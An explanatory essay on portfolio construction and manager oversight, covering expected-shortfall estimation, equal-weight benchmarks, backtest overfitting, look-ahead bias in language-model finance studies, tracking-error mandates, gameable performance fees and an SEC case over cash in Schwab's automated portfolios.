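### When minimising expected shortfall has no solution

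Estimating expected shortfall (ES) takes much more data than estimating variance, because ES depends only on the worst outcomes. With a small sample, an optimiser may be unable to find a portfolio that minimises ES. Suppose a fund has three months of percentage returns on two investments, A and B, and measures risk by the loss in the worst month.

| Portfolio | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
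| A only | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| B only | −3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 300% in A, −200% in B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000% in A, −900% in B | 7 | 10 | 7.5 |

If asset A happened to beat asset B in every month of the data, buying more A and selling more B keeps improving the worst month, so the measured risk falls without limit. Variance can't fall without limit because a sum of squares is never negative.

*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) proves that the problem affects every coherent risk measure, including ES. Under a coherent measure, the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose some portfolio had the lowest risk. The fund could add a position that buys A and sells B, which made money throughout the sample and therefore has a negative measured risk. The combined risk would be lower than the supposed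 minimum, so no lowest-risk portfolio can exist.

This happens whenever some combination of assets beats another combination throughout the sample, even if no single asset beats another. Such a pair is easier to find when there are more assets. If risk is measured by the single worst loss and returns are normal, the probability that a solution exists for N assets and T observations equals the chance of at least N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For ten assets, that is 3 per cent with 12 observations, 68 per cent with 20 and 99 per cent with 30. At the confidence levels institutions normally use for ES, a large portfolio needs about twice as many observations as assets just for a solution to exist.

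An accurate solution takes far more data. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how much an optimiser needs to choose among 100 assets using 97.5 per cent expected shortfall (ES), the measure in the new Basel rules. Bringing the true ES within 10 per cent of the best attainable takes 3,500 observations, or 14 years of daily returns. Getting within 5 per cent takes 7,200. If the optimiser minimised variance instead, the equivalent formula gives about 580 and 1,080. Heavy-tailed returns can nearly quadruple the number of observations needed for ES.

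An analyst who assumes normal returns and estimates only their averages and covariances needs about 680 observations to meet the 10 per cent standard. But *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) shows that this method can also fail to find an optimum, for VaR as well as ES. The method also discards information about extreme losses, and capturing that information is the main reason for using ES.

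These results qualify the advantage that ES had over VaR in the work of Embrechts and colleagues, who called ES robust because the solvency gap shrinks as the model approaches the truth. A model based on a short sample may be far from the truth. Banning short sales guarantees a solution, but the optimiser then puts as much money as the rules allow into whichever asset happened to do best, and the next sample may favour another. Regulators adopted ES only to measure risk, but Caccioli and colleagues expect banks to choose portfolios with it too, because "a binding constraint easily assumes the role of an objective function".

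### Equal weights as a rival

An investor can avoid estimation entirely by putting the same amount into each asset, a rule known as 1/N. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), the published version of the 2006 paper, compared this rule with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. No model was consistently better than 1/N in Sharpe ratio, turnover or certainty-equivalent return, which is the average return minus a penalty for variance.

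The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 version for four of the datasets. Except in the hindsight row, each optimised portfolio used only the previous 120 months of data.

| Method | US sectors, 1981–2002 | US industries, 1963–2004 | Countries, 1970–2001 | US shares by size and value, 1963–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Mean-variance with hindsight | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
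| Mean-variance | 0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Mean-variance with Bayes–Stein shrinkage | 0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Minimum variance, no short sales | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The hindsight row shows that optimisation could have achieved a lot with the right inputs. Without them, the mean-variance portfolio did worse than equal weights in all four datasets. Minimum variance without short sales did much better. It clearly beat equal weights in the last dataset and lost to them just as clearly in the first, but chance could explain the other two differences. Trading costs would widen some of these gaps. In the sector data, the mean-variance portfolio traded 119 per cent of its value each month, against 3 per cent for equal weights.

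A short calculation explains why the inputs need so much data. Let S* be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and S₁ that of equal weights. An investor who uses equal weights loses an amount proportional to S*² − S₁². An investor who knows the covariances exactly but estimates the expected returns from M months of data loses an average amount proportional to N/M, on the same scale. Optimising therefore wins on average only if:

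M > N / (S*² − S₁²)

With 25 assets and Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12, the number of months of past data, M, must exceed 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,090 (257 years). Investors typically use 60 or 120 months, but DeMiguel and colleagues, using figures based on US stocks, estimate that 25 assets require over 3,000 and 50 assets over 6,000.

Defenders of optimisation reply that the test gave it poor inputs. In *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued that the problem was estimating expected returns from short recent periods. They found that optimised portfolios usually did better than equal weights when the estimates came from longer samples, or even from simple but plausible assumptions. An article in Benefits Canada, a pensions industry magazine, likewise objected that equal weighting ignores essential investment knowledge. The reply is fair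 for a fund choosing between shares and bonds, where equal weighting would put half the money in each whatever its pensions required. It is weaker for a fund choosing among 200 similar shares, because few people have reliable opinions about them.

Other researchers have looked for better optimising rules. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* points out that the performance of many earlier corrections depends on the sample size. In *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, Li tested 13 rules whose proponents said they could beat equal weights. Li used many datasets as well as a popular set of American share portfolios, because a rule that wins on a few datasets may do so only because of which ones the researcher picked. Researchers who choose datasets in this way can make the same mistake as investors who choose last year's best manager.

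Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023 and deducted trading costs. No method beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, although more methods did so on at least one combination than in the original study. The method that most often beat equal weights on Sharpe ratio, mostly by small margins, gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's risk instead of its money. On the size-and-value data, a fund's choice between equal weights and plain mean-variance optimisation would depend on the measure it used. Optimisation, which had earned a Sharpe ratio of about zero in the original study, now earned 0.42 against 0.19 for equal weights, but its certainty-equivalent return was lower, at 0.34 per cent a month against 0.80.

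### Remedies for estimation error

Analysts have several ways to stop an optimiser from acting on noise. The table applies them to the example of two equally good assets, whose estimated returns are 9 and 8 per cent. Every portfolio of the two has a true expected return of 8 per cent.

| Method | Weights | True volatility |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 635% and −535% | 25.9% |
| Shrinkage, halfway to the average | 343% and −243% | 21.6% |
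| Black–Litterman | 112% and −12% | 20.0% |
| Ban on short sales | 100% and 0% | 20.0% |
| Robust optimisation, returns uncertain by 1 point | 100% and 0% | 20.0% |
| Minimum variance | 50% and 50% | 19.9% |

Shrinkage moves each estimate towards a common value. Here, halving the gap between the estimates still leaves an extreme portfolio. DeMiguel and colleagues found the same in real data, where their Bayes–Stein method moved expected returns 31 to 66 per cent of the way towards a common value but left the weights closer to the uncorrected ones than to the best ones. Analysts can also shrink covariances. According to Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, this is effective at reducing the extra risk but doesn't generally stop the weights from fluctuating.

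Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed their method at Goldman Sachs in the early 1990s. It works backwards from the market portfolio to find the expected returns that would make that portfolio the best choice. In the example, the market holds equal amounts of both assets, so their implied returns are equal. The investor then adds a view, such as that the first asset will do better by 1 point, and says how uncertain it is. If the investor trusts the market's gap of zero to within 1 point and the view only to within 3, the combined forecast is a gap of 0.1 points. The method gives sensible portfolios when the investor has few views, but someone has to choose the confidence levels, and an overconfident manager can bring back the original problem.

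Weight limits are easier to explain to a board than shrinkage. For a minimum-variance portfolio, banning short sales has much the same effect as shrinking the covariances. But limits can hide instability. Kondor and colleagues note that many weights end up exactly at the limit, and that which ones do changes with a new sample. In the DeMiguel study, limits worked best when combined with some shrinkage of expected returns. The minimum-variance portfolio without short sales is the extreme case, because it ignores estimates of expected returns altogether.

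Robust optimisation chooses the portfolio that does best in the worst plausible case. If each return in the example could be 1 point higher or lower than its estimate, selling the second asset short would no longer look profitable. In one version that DeMiguel and colleagues discuss, the solution blends the mean-variance and minimum-variance portfolios, with more weight on the minimum-variance portfolio the more averse the investor is to uncertainty.

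All these methods replace some of the data with an assumption made in advance, such as that the market is roughly right. When data are scarce, the assumption largely determines the portfolio. Caccioli and colleagues warn that a correction strong enough to stabilise expected shortfall on realistic samples would practically suppress the information in them. A board should therefore ask what portfolio its managers' method would choose with no data, since the actual portfolio may be close to that one.

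### Choosing among backtests

Institutions also use past data to choose whole strategies. A backtest simulates how a strategy would have performed on that data, and a researcher can run thousands of backtests with little computation. A single trading rule with five possible look-back periods, five thresholds and four holding periods has 100 versions.

Suppose none of the versions has any skill, so each has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. Their measured annual Sharpe ratios will still vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1 over one year and about 1/√y over y years. The highest of 100 independent results is on average 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The table shows the average measured Sharpe ratio of the version that scores highest.

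| Strategies tested | One year of data | Five years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

The best of 100 independent, useless strategies should show a five-year Sharpe ratio of 1.1, which would impress most boards. Similar strategies tend to succeed and fail together, so 100 versions of one rule may count as only ten or twenty independent attempts. But even the best of ten should show a Sharpe ratio of 0.7.

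David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the deflated Sharpe ratio in 2014 to correct for this search. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio, S, with S₀, the value the best of the tested strategies should reach by luck:

DSR = Φ[ (S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃S + (γ₄ − 1)S²/4) ]

Here T is the number of returns, S and S₀ are Sharpe ratios per period, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. The skewness γ₃ and the kurtosis γ₄, which measures how heavy the tails are, adjust for returns that aren't normally distributed.

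Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.6 over 1,250 days. A test that ignores the search would give 99.98 per cent confidence that the strategy has some skill. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of trials, is 86 per cent, below the usual 95 per cent hurdle. It falls to 82 per cent if the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. But a researcher who discloses only ten of the 100 trials can report 98 per cent. The correction is only as reliable as the record of failed trials, and the person who keeps that record often wants the strategy approved.

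Bailey, López de Prado and two co-authors also devised a way to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting. It tests the selection process itself:

1. The researcher collects the returns of every strategy tried and divides the period into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
2. The researcher picks eight blocks, finds the strategy with the best results in them, and records how it ranks in the other eight.
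3. The researcher repeats this for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks from 16.

The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the winner ranks below the median in the remaining blocks. If it is about 50 per cent, choosing the best backtest works no better than choosing at random. This method also needs the results of the failed strategies, and it can't detect a fault that affects every block, such as leaving out trading costs.

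The search can also extend across a whole profession. In 2016 Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu catalogued 316 factors that researchers had proposed to explain differences in share returns. They argued that a new factor should have a t-ratio above 3, instead of the customary 2. For a strategy's excess return, the t-ratio is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. If 300 factors were all useless, about 14 would have a t-ratio above 2 by luck, but only about one would have a t-ratio above 3.

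A higher hurdle also rejects more strategies that work. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and 25 years of data has a 69 per cent chance of passing a hurdle of 2, but only a 31 per cent chance of passing a hurdle of 3. Critics also dispute how bad the published record is. Andrew Chen pointed out in 2021 that dozens of published factors have t-ratios above 6, and luck would produce a t-ratio that high only about once in 500 million attempts. Theis Jensen, Bryan Kelly and Lasse Pedersen (2023) found that most factors could be replicated and also worked in a dataset covering 93 countries. A fund doesn't have to settle this dispute to assess a manager's private backtest, which hasn't been through the scrutiny that published factors have survived.

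Thomas Wiecki and colleagues (2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 strategies that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform for developing trading algorithms. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. Volatility and the largest past fall in value were better predictors. The more backtests a user had run, the larger the gap between simulated and later results, which is what overfitting would produce. The relationship must be weak partly because the later records were short, some covering only about six months. If true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of skill would explain only a fifth of the variation in one-year results, though that is still far more than the backtests explained.

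### Backtests that contain the future

A backtest can mislead even if a researcher runs it only once. Look-ahead bias occurs when a simulated decision uses information that nobody had at the time, for instance when a strategy trades in January on accounts that a company published in March. Language models make this mistake much harder to avoid. A model trained on text up to 2025 has probably learned which companies prospered after 2018, so that information may affect its answer even if a researcher asks it to choose shares using only news from 2018.

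Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, describe two ways that information from after the test period can enter a test of a language model. The first is through the model's training data. A stated cut-off date doesn't fully prevent this, because some models give specific details of later events. The second is through the documents a system retrieves during the test. Websites often change an article without changing its date, and search engines rank pages partly by clicks and links that came later. In 2025 research they cite, searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned results influenced by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

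Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance, published at leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 26.8 per cent acknowledged look-ahead bias, and 1.2 per cent mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. If 90 of 100 companies gain 8 per cent and the other ten lose everything, the average return is −2.8 per cent, but a test on the survivors gives 8 per cent. The review's counts don't show how many results were wrong, because a paper could have used clean data without mentioning either bias.

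Correcting for the number of trials doesn't fix contamination, because a contaminated strategy can look excellent on the first attempt. It will also do well in every block of past data if the model has memorised the whole period. Kong and colleagues recommend using archived documents that show exactly what was available on each date, and testing on open models, whose training is easier to examine. Removing company names and dates from the text may also help, although a model might still identify a famous event.

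The safest test uses only data from after the model's training ended, but there is little of it. Nine months of returns give an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.15, so a strategy would need a measured Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to reach a t-ratio of 2. The fund has to start a new record if it then switches to a newer model.

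## Setting benchmarks and fees for hired managers

After choosing a manager, a fund has to decide how to judge and pay them. Raw returns are a poor guide because they depend mostly on the market. A manager who earns 12 per cent when similar shares return 15 has done badly. Institutions therefore compare a manager's returns with a benchmark that shows what the money could have earned without the manager. For a whole fund, CFA Institute (2021) describes a passively investable benchmark as a mix of several broad market indexes that reflects how much risk the investor will accept.

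A mandate usually combines a benchmark with a limit on tracking error and one or more fees. Each term rewards something different.

| Term | What it rewards | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | A higher return than the index | Whether the index suits the pensions |
| Tracking-error limit | Staying close to the index | Losses on the index itself |
| Fee on assets | Attracting and keeping clients' money | Returns, if clients rarely leave |
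| Performance fee | Gains above the benchmark or a fixed rate | Losses, which fall on the client |

Suppose a manager receives 20 per cent of any gain. One strategy gains 2 per cent for certain, while another has an equal chance of gaining 22 per cent or losing 20. The second strategy has half the average return, 1 per cent, but it pays the manager an average of 2.2 per cent of the fund instead of 0.4.

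Alankar, Maymin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Tracking Error and the Total Portfolio Approach*, argue that tracking error is itself a proxy for the largest fall in value a board could tolerate, and recommend starting from that loss. If shares fell by 50 per cent, roughly as in 2008, a mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds might lose about 30 per cent. Active positions tend to lose money in the same crises, so a board that could tolerate a 35 per cent loss could accept about 5 percentage points of loss from active positions. All five researchers work for Janus Henderson, which sells the kind of strategies they favour, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on those strategies.

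A tracking-error limit also becomes stricter in a crisis. If a manager's positions have a tracking error of 3 points in calm markets and volatility doubles, the figure rises to about 6. Under a limit of 4, the manager has to cut those positions by a third, probably when prices are low.

### Work that nobody measures

In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why a bonus can do harm even when it is based on an accurate measure. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. In the simplest case, the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work for fixed pay and doesn't mind which tasks it goes to.

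A portfolio manager might spend 20 hours a week looking for shares that will rise and 20 hours checking how easily the fund could sell its holdings in a crisis. If the fund adds a bonus for this year's return, an hour of looking for shares earns the manager more than an hour of checking. In the model, even a tiny bonus moves all 40 hours to looking for shares. If the checks are essential, the fund would do better to pay a fixed salary.

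Real managers also care about their reputations and about doing the job properly, so the shift would usually be smaller. But a larger bonus still increases the temptation to neglect the checks, and the fund may not notice until it has to sell.

A fund can also restrict how its manager trades. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* analyses the best contract for a manager whose effort improves their forecasts. Under certain conditions, that contract pays the manager relative to a benchmark, but the fund also has to restrict trading, because the manager could otherwise cancel the incentive through their own trades.

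### Tracking error and total risk

Richard Roll showed in 1992 that a manager can follow a benchmark mandate perfectly and still produce an inefficient portfolio. The manager in his analysis has to beat the benchmark by a set amount, G, with as little tracking error as possible:

minimise: Var(R_P − R_B)

subject to: E[R_P] − E[R_B] = G

R_P is the portfolio's return and R_B the benchmark's. If D is the difference between them, the portfolio's total variance is:

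Var(R_P) = Var(R_B) + Var(D) + 2 × Cov(R_B, D)

The manager minimises only Var(D). The last term is positive when the manager's active positions tend to gain and lose with the benchmark, and nothing in the mandate discourages this.

Suppose there are three assets with independent returns. A has an expected return of 4 per cent and a volatility of 10 per cent. B and C have expected returns of 6 and 8 per cent respectively, and both have a volatility of 20 per cent. The fund asks its manager to beat the benchmark by 0.7 percentage points.

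| Portfolio | A | B | C | Expected return | Volatility | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 30% | 60% | 10% | 5.6% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Lowest tracking error | 10% | 65% | 25% | 6.3% | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Lower total risk | 30% | 25% | 45% | 6.3% | 10.7% | 9.9% |

B is as risky as C and has a lower return, so the benchmark holds far too much of it. The portfolio in the last row corrects this and has a higher return than the benchmark with less risk. But its tracking error is 9.9 points, so a manager who minimises tracking error keeps the excess B and even buys a little more.

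The active positions in Roll's solution do not depend on the benchmark. The manager's portfolio is efficient if the benchmark is, but otherwise it keeps the benchmark's inefficiency. In *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints* (2003), Jorion writes that these portfolios are seriously inefficient unless the client adds further constraints.

Roll suggested limiting the portfolio's beta, its sensitivity to movements in the benchmark, as *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints* recounts. Jorion considered a limit on total volatility. Chow, in *Portfolio Selection Based on Return, Risk, and Relative Performance*, puts both kinds of risk in the objective, which could be written as:

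maximise: E[R_P] − (λ/2) × Var(R_P) − (κ/2) × Var(R_P − R_B)

The board then has to choose κ (kappa), the weight on tracking error, as well as λ.

An imperfect benchmark can still be useful in a pay contract. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2021), in *Carrot and Stick*, model a client whose manager has better information and a different attitude to risk. If the fee rises and falls equally with performance against a suitable benchmark, even an inefficient one, the client can get close to the right level of risk and keep nearly all the value of the manager's information. A performance fee that never falls below zero is not symmetric in this way.

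Benchmarks for individual managers also don't guarantee the overall mix the board chose. CFA Institute's *Evaluating Benchmark Misfit Risk* (2022) describes a hypothetical portfolio with 14 market segments. The policy benchmark had a volatility of 11.1 per cent, but the volatility of the funds' actual market exposures was only 9.9 per cent because the managers had strayed outside their segments. The managers' choice of investments added enough risk to bring total volatility to 11.3 per cent, so a board looking only at that total would have thought it had the market exposure it asked for.

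### Taking more risk after a bad half-year

Investors often judge funds by calendar year and send most new money to the best performers. This gives a manager who is behind in June a reason to gamble. Suppose the manager is 5 points behind the benchmark and has no skill. If active returns over the second half have a standard deviation of 3 points, the chance of catching up is about 5 per cent. Tripling the active risk raises that chance to 29 per cent. It also raises the chance of losing a further 10 points from almost nothing to 13 per cent, but the clients bear most of that loss.

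In 1996, Keith Brown, W. V. Harlow and Laura Starks tested this idea on 334 American growth funds, using data from 1976 to 1991. They found that funds with poor results by the middle of the year raised their volatility in the rest of the year more than funds with good results did.

Jeffrey Busse repeated the test with daily returns in 2001, and the effect disappeared. He attributed the earlier finding to biases in volatilities estimated from monthly returns. In 2009 Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found that managers who were behind took more risk when markets were strong, but less when markets were weak and they were more likely to lose their jobs. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a manager borrows less after losses to keep the fund from closing. A board therefore can't assume that a manager who is behind will gamble, because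 the incentive depends on what the manager would gain by catching up and lose by falling further behind.

### Benchmarks chosen by the people they judge

A manager who chooses the benchmark can beat it without picking individual shares. If small companies' shares return 12 per cent a year and large companies' shares return 8 per cent, a fund that holds shares in every small company will beat a large-company index by 4 percentage points a year.

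Berk Sensoy found in 2009 that almost a third of actively managed, diversified American share funds named a benchmark that didn't match their investment style. Funds that beat these mismatched benchmarks attracted more new money, even after he controlled for performance against a more suitable index. This is good evidence that a poor benchmark can benefit the manager, but not that every mismatch was deliberate, because a fund may name a famous index simply because its customers recognise it.

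Firms that run an institution's whole portfolio have a similar opportunity. In *The CFAI's Proposed GIPS for OCIOs Will be Tested by Goodhart's Law*, Schroeder examined a draft reporting standard that grouped these portfolios by their target mix of assets instead of their actual mix. A firm could set a target of 49 per cent in growth assets, hold 60 per cent on average, and compare itself with more cautious portfolios. If growth assets earned 5 percentage points a year more than the rest, the extra 11 percentage points in growth assets would add 0.55 points to the annual return. Schroeder, who runs a business that monitors these firms, was predicting their behaviour and did not report actual cases.

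### Public pension funds against index funds

Richard Ennis, who co-founded the consultancy EnnisKnupp, argues that American public pension funds hide poor results behind easy benchmarks. In CFA Institute's *Are Institutional Investors Meeting Their Goals?* (2024), he estimates that a composite of 54 large funds returned 6.1 per cent a year between fiscal 2008 and 2023, against 7.3 per cent for a mix of passive indexes with similar market exposure. Over 15 years, $1 billion would grow to about $2.43 billion at the lower rate and $2.88 billion at the higher one, if no pensions were paid out.

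Ennis compares the composite with the fixed combination of indexes whose returns most closely follow it, rather than with the funds' own benchmarks. He treats that combination's return as what the funds could have earned cheaply with the same risk. *A warning on alts from abroad* describes an earlier version of this comparison, with 59 funds and four indexes. The funds trailed the combination by 1.21 per cent a year over 13 years, and fell behind in 12 of those years.

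In *Cost, Performance, and Benchmark Bias of Public Pension Funds*, Ennis studied 24 state funds that trailed passive investment by 1.4 per cent a year over a decade but reported beating their own benchmarks by 0.3 per cent. In BNN Bloomberg's *Pension Veteran Tears Into Public Funds for ‘Bogus Benchmarking’*, he objects that the staff and consultants who build the portfolios often design the benchmarks too, and that many fund officials receive bonuses for beating them.

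Ennis blames costs, which he estimates at 1.3 per cent of assets a year for state funds, and the number of managers. Large funds employ 182 on average, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Do Public Pensions Need a Shift in Investment Strategies?* If each had an equal share of the money and an independent tracking error of 4 points, the fund's overall tracking error would be only 0.3 points, so it would be paying active management fees for something close to an index. In a 2025 article for CFA Institute, Ennis put the waste from inefficient diversification at $50 billion a year on $5 trillion of assets.

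Critics object to the period these comparisons cover. *How Do Public Pension Plan Returns Compare to Simple Index Investing?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reviews several studies that found public plans 0.9 to 1.6 per cent a year behind index portfolios. It notes that the studies cover years when simple index investing did unusually well and omit the 2022 downturn, when many plans reported much higher returns than index portfolios. But it adds that some of that advantage may come from how plans report returns, possibly because appraisals lag. Ennis's 2024 comparison includes 2022. He defends starting in 2008 by arguing that before then private markets were smaller and less competitive, and accounting rules did not yet require funds to value private assets at market prices.

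Swedroe replies in *The Long-Run Performance of US Public Pension Funds* with a longer record. State funds' private equity and property earned 9.38 per cent a year over 24 years, 2.67 percentage points more than a passive mix of 70 per cent shares and 30 per cent bonds. This weakens the claim that alternative investments have always been a waste, but it doesn't show that whole funds beat an index. Private equity also involves a lot of borrowing, so the 70/30 mix may be too easy a benchmark.

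Ennis's comparison also has weaknesses. He chooses the index mix after seeing the returns, and a fixed mix can't reflect changes in a fund's policy. A fund may also have needs that the comparison ignores. A reader commenting on Capitol Fax's *TRS responds to Ennis* (2022) pointed out that an underfunded plan has to keep a larger share of its assets safe to pay pensions in a downturn. If a plan needs $10 billion for this, that is 25 per cent of its assets if it holds $40 billion, but only 11 per cent if it holds $90 billion.

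The evidence that public funds lagged after 2008 is strong, partly because the shortfall is close to the estimated costs. The exact figure of 1.2 per cent is less certain and could be smaller over a different period. Even so, a board learns little from a report that staff beat a benchmark they designed themselves, and it can easily add the return on a fixed mix of index funds for comparison.

### Fees that pay for hidden risk

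A manager who sells insurance against rare losses can also collect performance fees on the good returns earned before a loss occurs. Suppose the manager of a 100 million fund sells contracts that pay out a total of 111.1 million if an event with a 10 per cent probability happens within the year. Ignoring interest, a fair price for the contracts is 11.1 million. If the event doesn't happen, the fund has 111.1 million, a return of 11.1 per cent. If it does, the fund loses everything. The average result is 0.9 × 111.1, or 100 million, so the manager has added nothing.

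The chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If 100 managers did this independently, about 59 could show a pension board five perfect years. With a performance fee of 20 per cent, each manager would collect 2.2 million in the first year if the event didn't happen.

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) prove a general version of this result. If a skilled manager's excess returns multiply the fund's value by P, an unskilled manager can produce exactly the same record with a probability of at least 1/P, without knowing how the skilled manager invests. Beating the safe return by 10 per cent a year for ten years makes P equal to 2.59, so an imitator can have a 38.6 per cent chance of matching the record. On a $100 million fund with a 2 per cent management fee and a 20 per cent performance fee, the skilled manager would earn over $80 million in ten years, and the imitator could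 expect to earn more than $40 million.

The usual reforms reduce the problem less than one might expect. Under a high-water mark, for example, the manager earns a performance fee only when the fund exceeds its previous peak. The imitator's fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses, so the rule doesn't reduce the imitator's fees.

Deferring the bonus gives the loss more time to appear. In the first example, paying after five years instead of one raises the chance of a collapse before payday from 10 to 41 per cent. But the fund grows quickly as long as it survives, so the bonus grows too. In Foster and Young's ten-year example, the final bonus is $43 million if the fund survives. Their working paper calls this the expected value, but the chance of survival is 38.6 per cent. A manager with no skill can therefore still expect a bonus of about $17 million, plus the management fees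 collected along the way.

Requiring managers to invest their own money doesn't separate the two types either. The imitator's bets are fairly priced, so they don't lower the average value of the imitator's own stake.

A clawback makes a manager return past pay after a loss. Foster and Young prove that any penalty large enough to deter a risk-neutral imitator also deters the skilled manager being imitated. Suppose the manager in the first example has to deposit 20 million, which the client keeps if the fund collapses. The imitator has a 90 per cent chance of earning 2.2 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing 20 million, so the average gain is about zero. A skilled manager who can earn 11.1 per cent without that risk could make 2.2 million by investing the 20 million privately, and so has no reason to accept the contract.

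This proof assumes that the manager cares only about average earnings and that the skilled manager could invest the deposit equally well elsewhere. A much smaller penalty may deter a manager who fears bankruptcy or prosecution. Clawbacks and deferred pay are therefore still worth having, especially for a fund's own investment chief, who, as Alankar and colleagues describe, may receive a bonus for steady gains and leave before the large loss comes. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* presents a more optimistic view of pay contracts and proposes varying the payment dates with the manager's cumulative results.

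Foster and Young (2010) argue in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from imitators. To tell them apart, the client also needs to see the positions. A board that could see the contracts in the first example would know that the 11.1 per cent return came from taking a 10 per cent chance of ruin.

Investors can pay heavily for performance even when nobody is hiding anything. CAIA Association gives the example of an investor who puts $100 into a hedge fund that loses 20 per cent and closes. The investor moves the remaining $80 to another fund, which gains 25 per cent and brings the total back to $100. The second manager then takes 20 per cent of the $20 gain, leaving $96. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2020) found that such effects raised performance fees to about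 50 per cent of hedge funds' combined profits, although contracts typically specified about 20 per cent.

### Screening managers by one trait

Past returns are weak evidence of skill, so boards and their consultants look for other signs. A popular one is conviction, meaning how far a manager's holdings differ from the benchmark. A manager has to depart from an index to beat it, and some studies have found that funds with more distinctive portfolios did better, though others dispute this.

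Lamont argues in *Goodhart's Law of Active Management* that such a sign would stop working once clients relied on it. If clients hired only managers with ten holdings, every manager would cut their portfolio to ten. Concentration also makes a lack of skill harder to detect. Suppose each share's return varies independently around the benchmark's with a volatility of 30 per cent. A portfolio of ten equal holdings then has a tracking error of 9.5 points, compared with 3 points for a portfolio of 100. A manager who adds 2 points a year would need about 90 years to reach a t-ratio of 2 with ten holdings, and 9 years with 100.

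Lamont cites research on Scandinavian regulators who investigated closet indexers, funds that charge for active management but stay close to an index. The funds responded by making their portfolios more active rather than lowering their fees, and their performance got worse. The researchers compared them with similar European funds that were not investigated, so this is better evidence than Lamont's thought experiment, although it concerns pressure from regulators rather than clients.

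Lamont works for Acadian, an asset manager that picks investments with quantitative models. Such firms often hold many different stocks, so they could lose business if clients insisted on concentrated portfolios. His advice not to rely on one easily copied trait is still sensible. A minimum level of activity can rule out a closet indexer, but a board that keeps raising the minimum is mostly choosing managers who take more risk.

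### Cash in Schwab's automated portfolios

A provider's own interests can also influence what a portfolio holds. In 2015 the American broker Charles Schwab launched Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, an automated service that chose and managed investments without charging an advisory fee. Each portfolio held some cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

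*Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) describes a case by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, against three Schwab subsidiaries. Between March 2015 and November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their portfolios. But its own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would reduce clients' returns without reducing their risk. The SEC's enforcement director said the amount depended on "how much money the company wanted to make". The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

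Charles Schwab replied in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) that cash belongs in any sound investment strategy, that it had dealt with the disclosure problems years earlier, and that clients could avoid an advisory fee by letting it hold some of their money in cash. This could be a reasonable bargain for a client who understood it. Suppose a client with $100,000 holds $10,000 in cash, and the bank earns 2 points more on it than it pays. The bank makes $200 a year, equivalent to an advisory fee of 0.2 per cent, but the client gives up $500 if their other investments return 5 points more than the cash.

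The provider had set the cash requirement in its own interest, so such a portfolio could have served the client badly even if an optimiser had chosen the rest of it perfectly. A client who compared services by advisory fees would have seen no cost.

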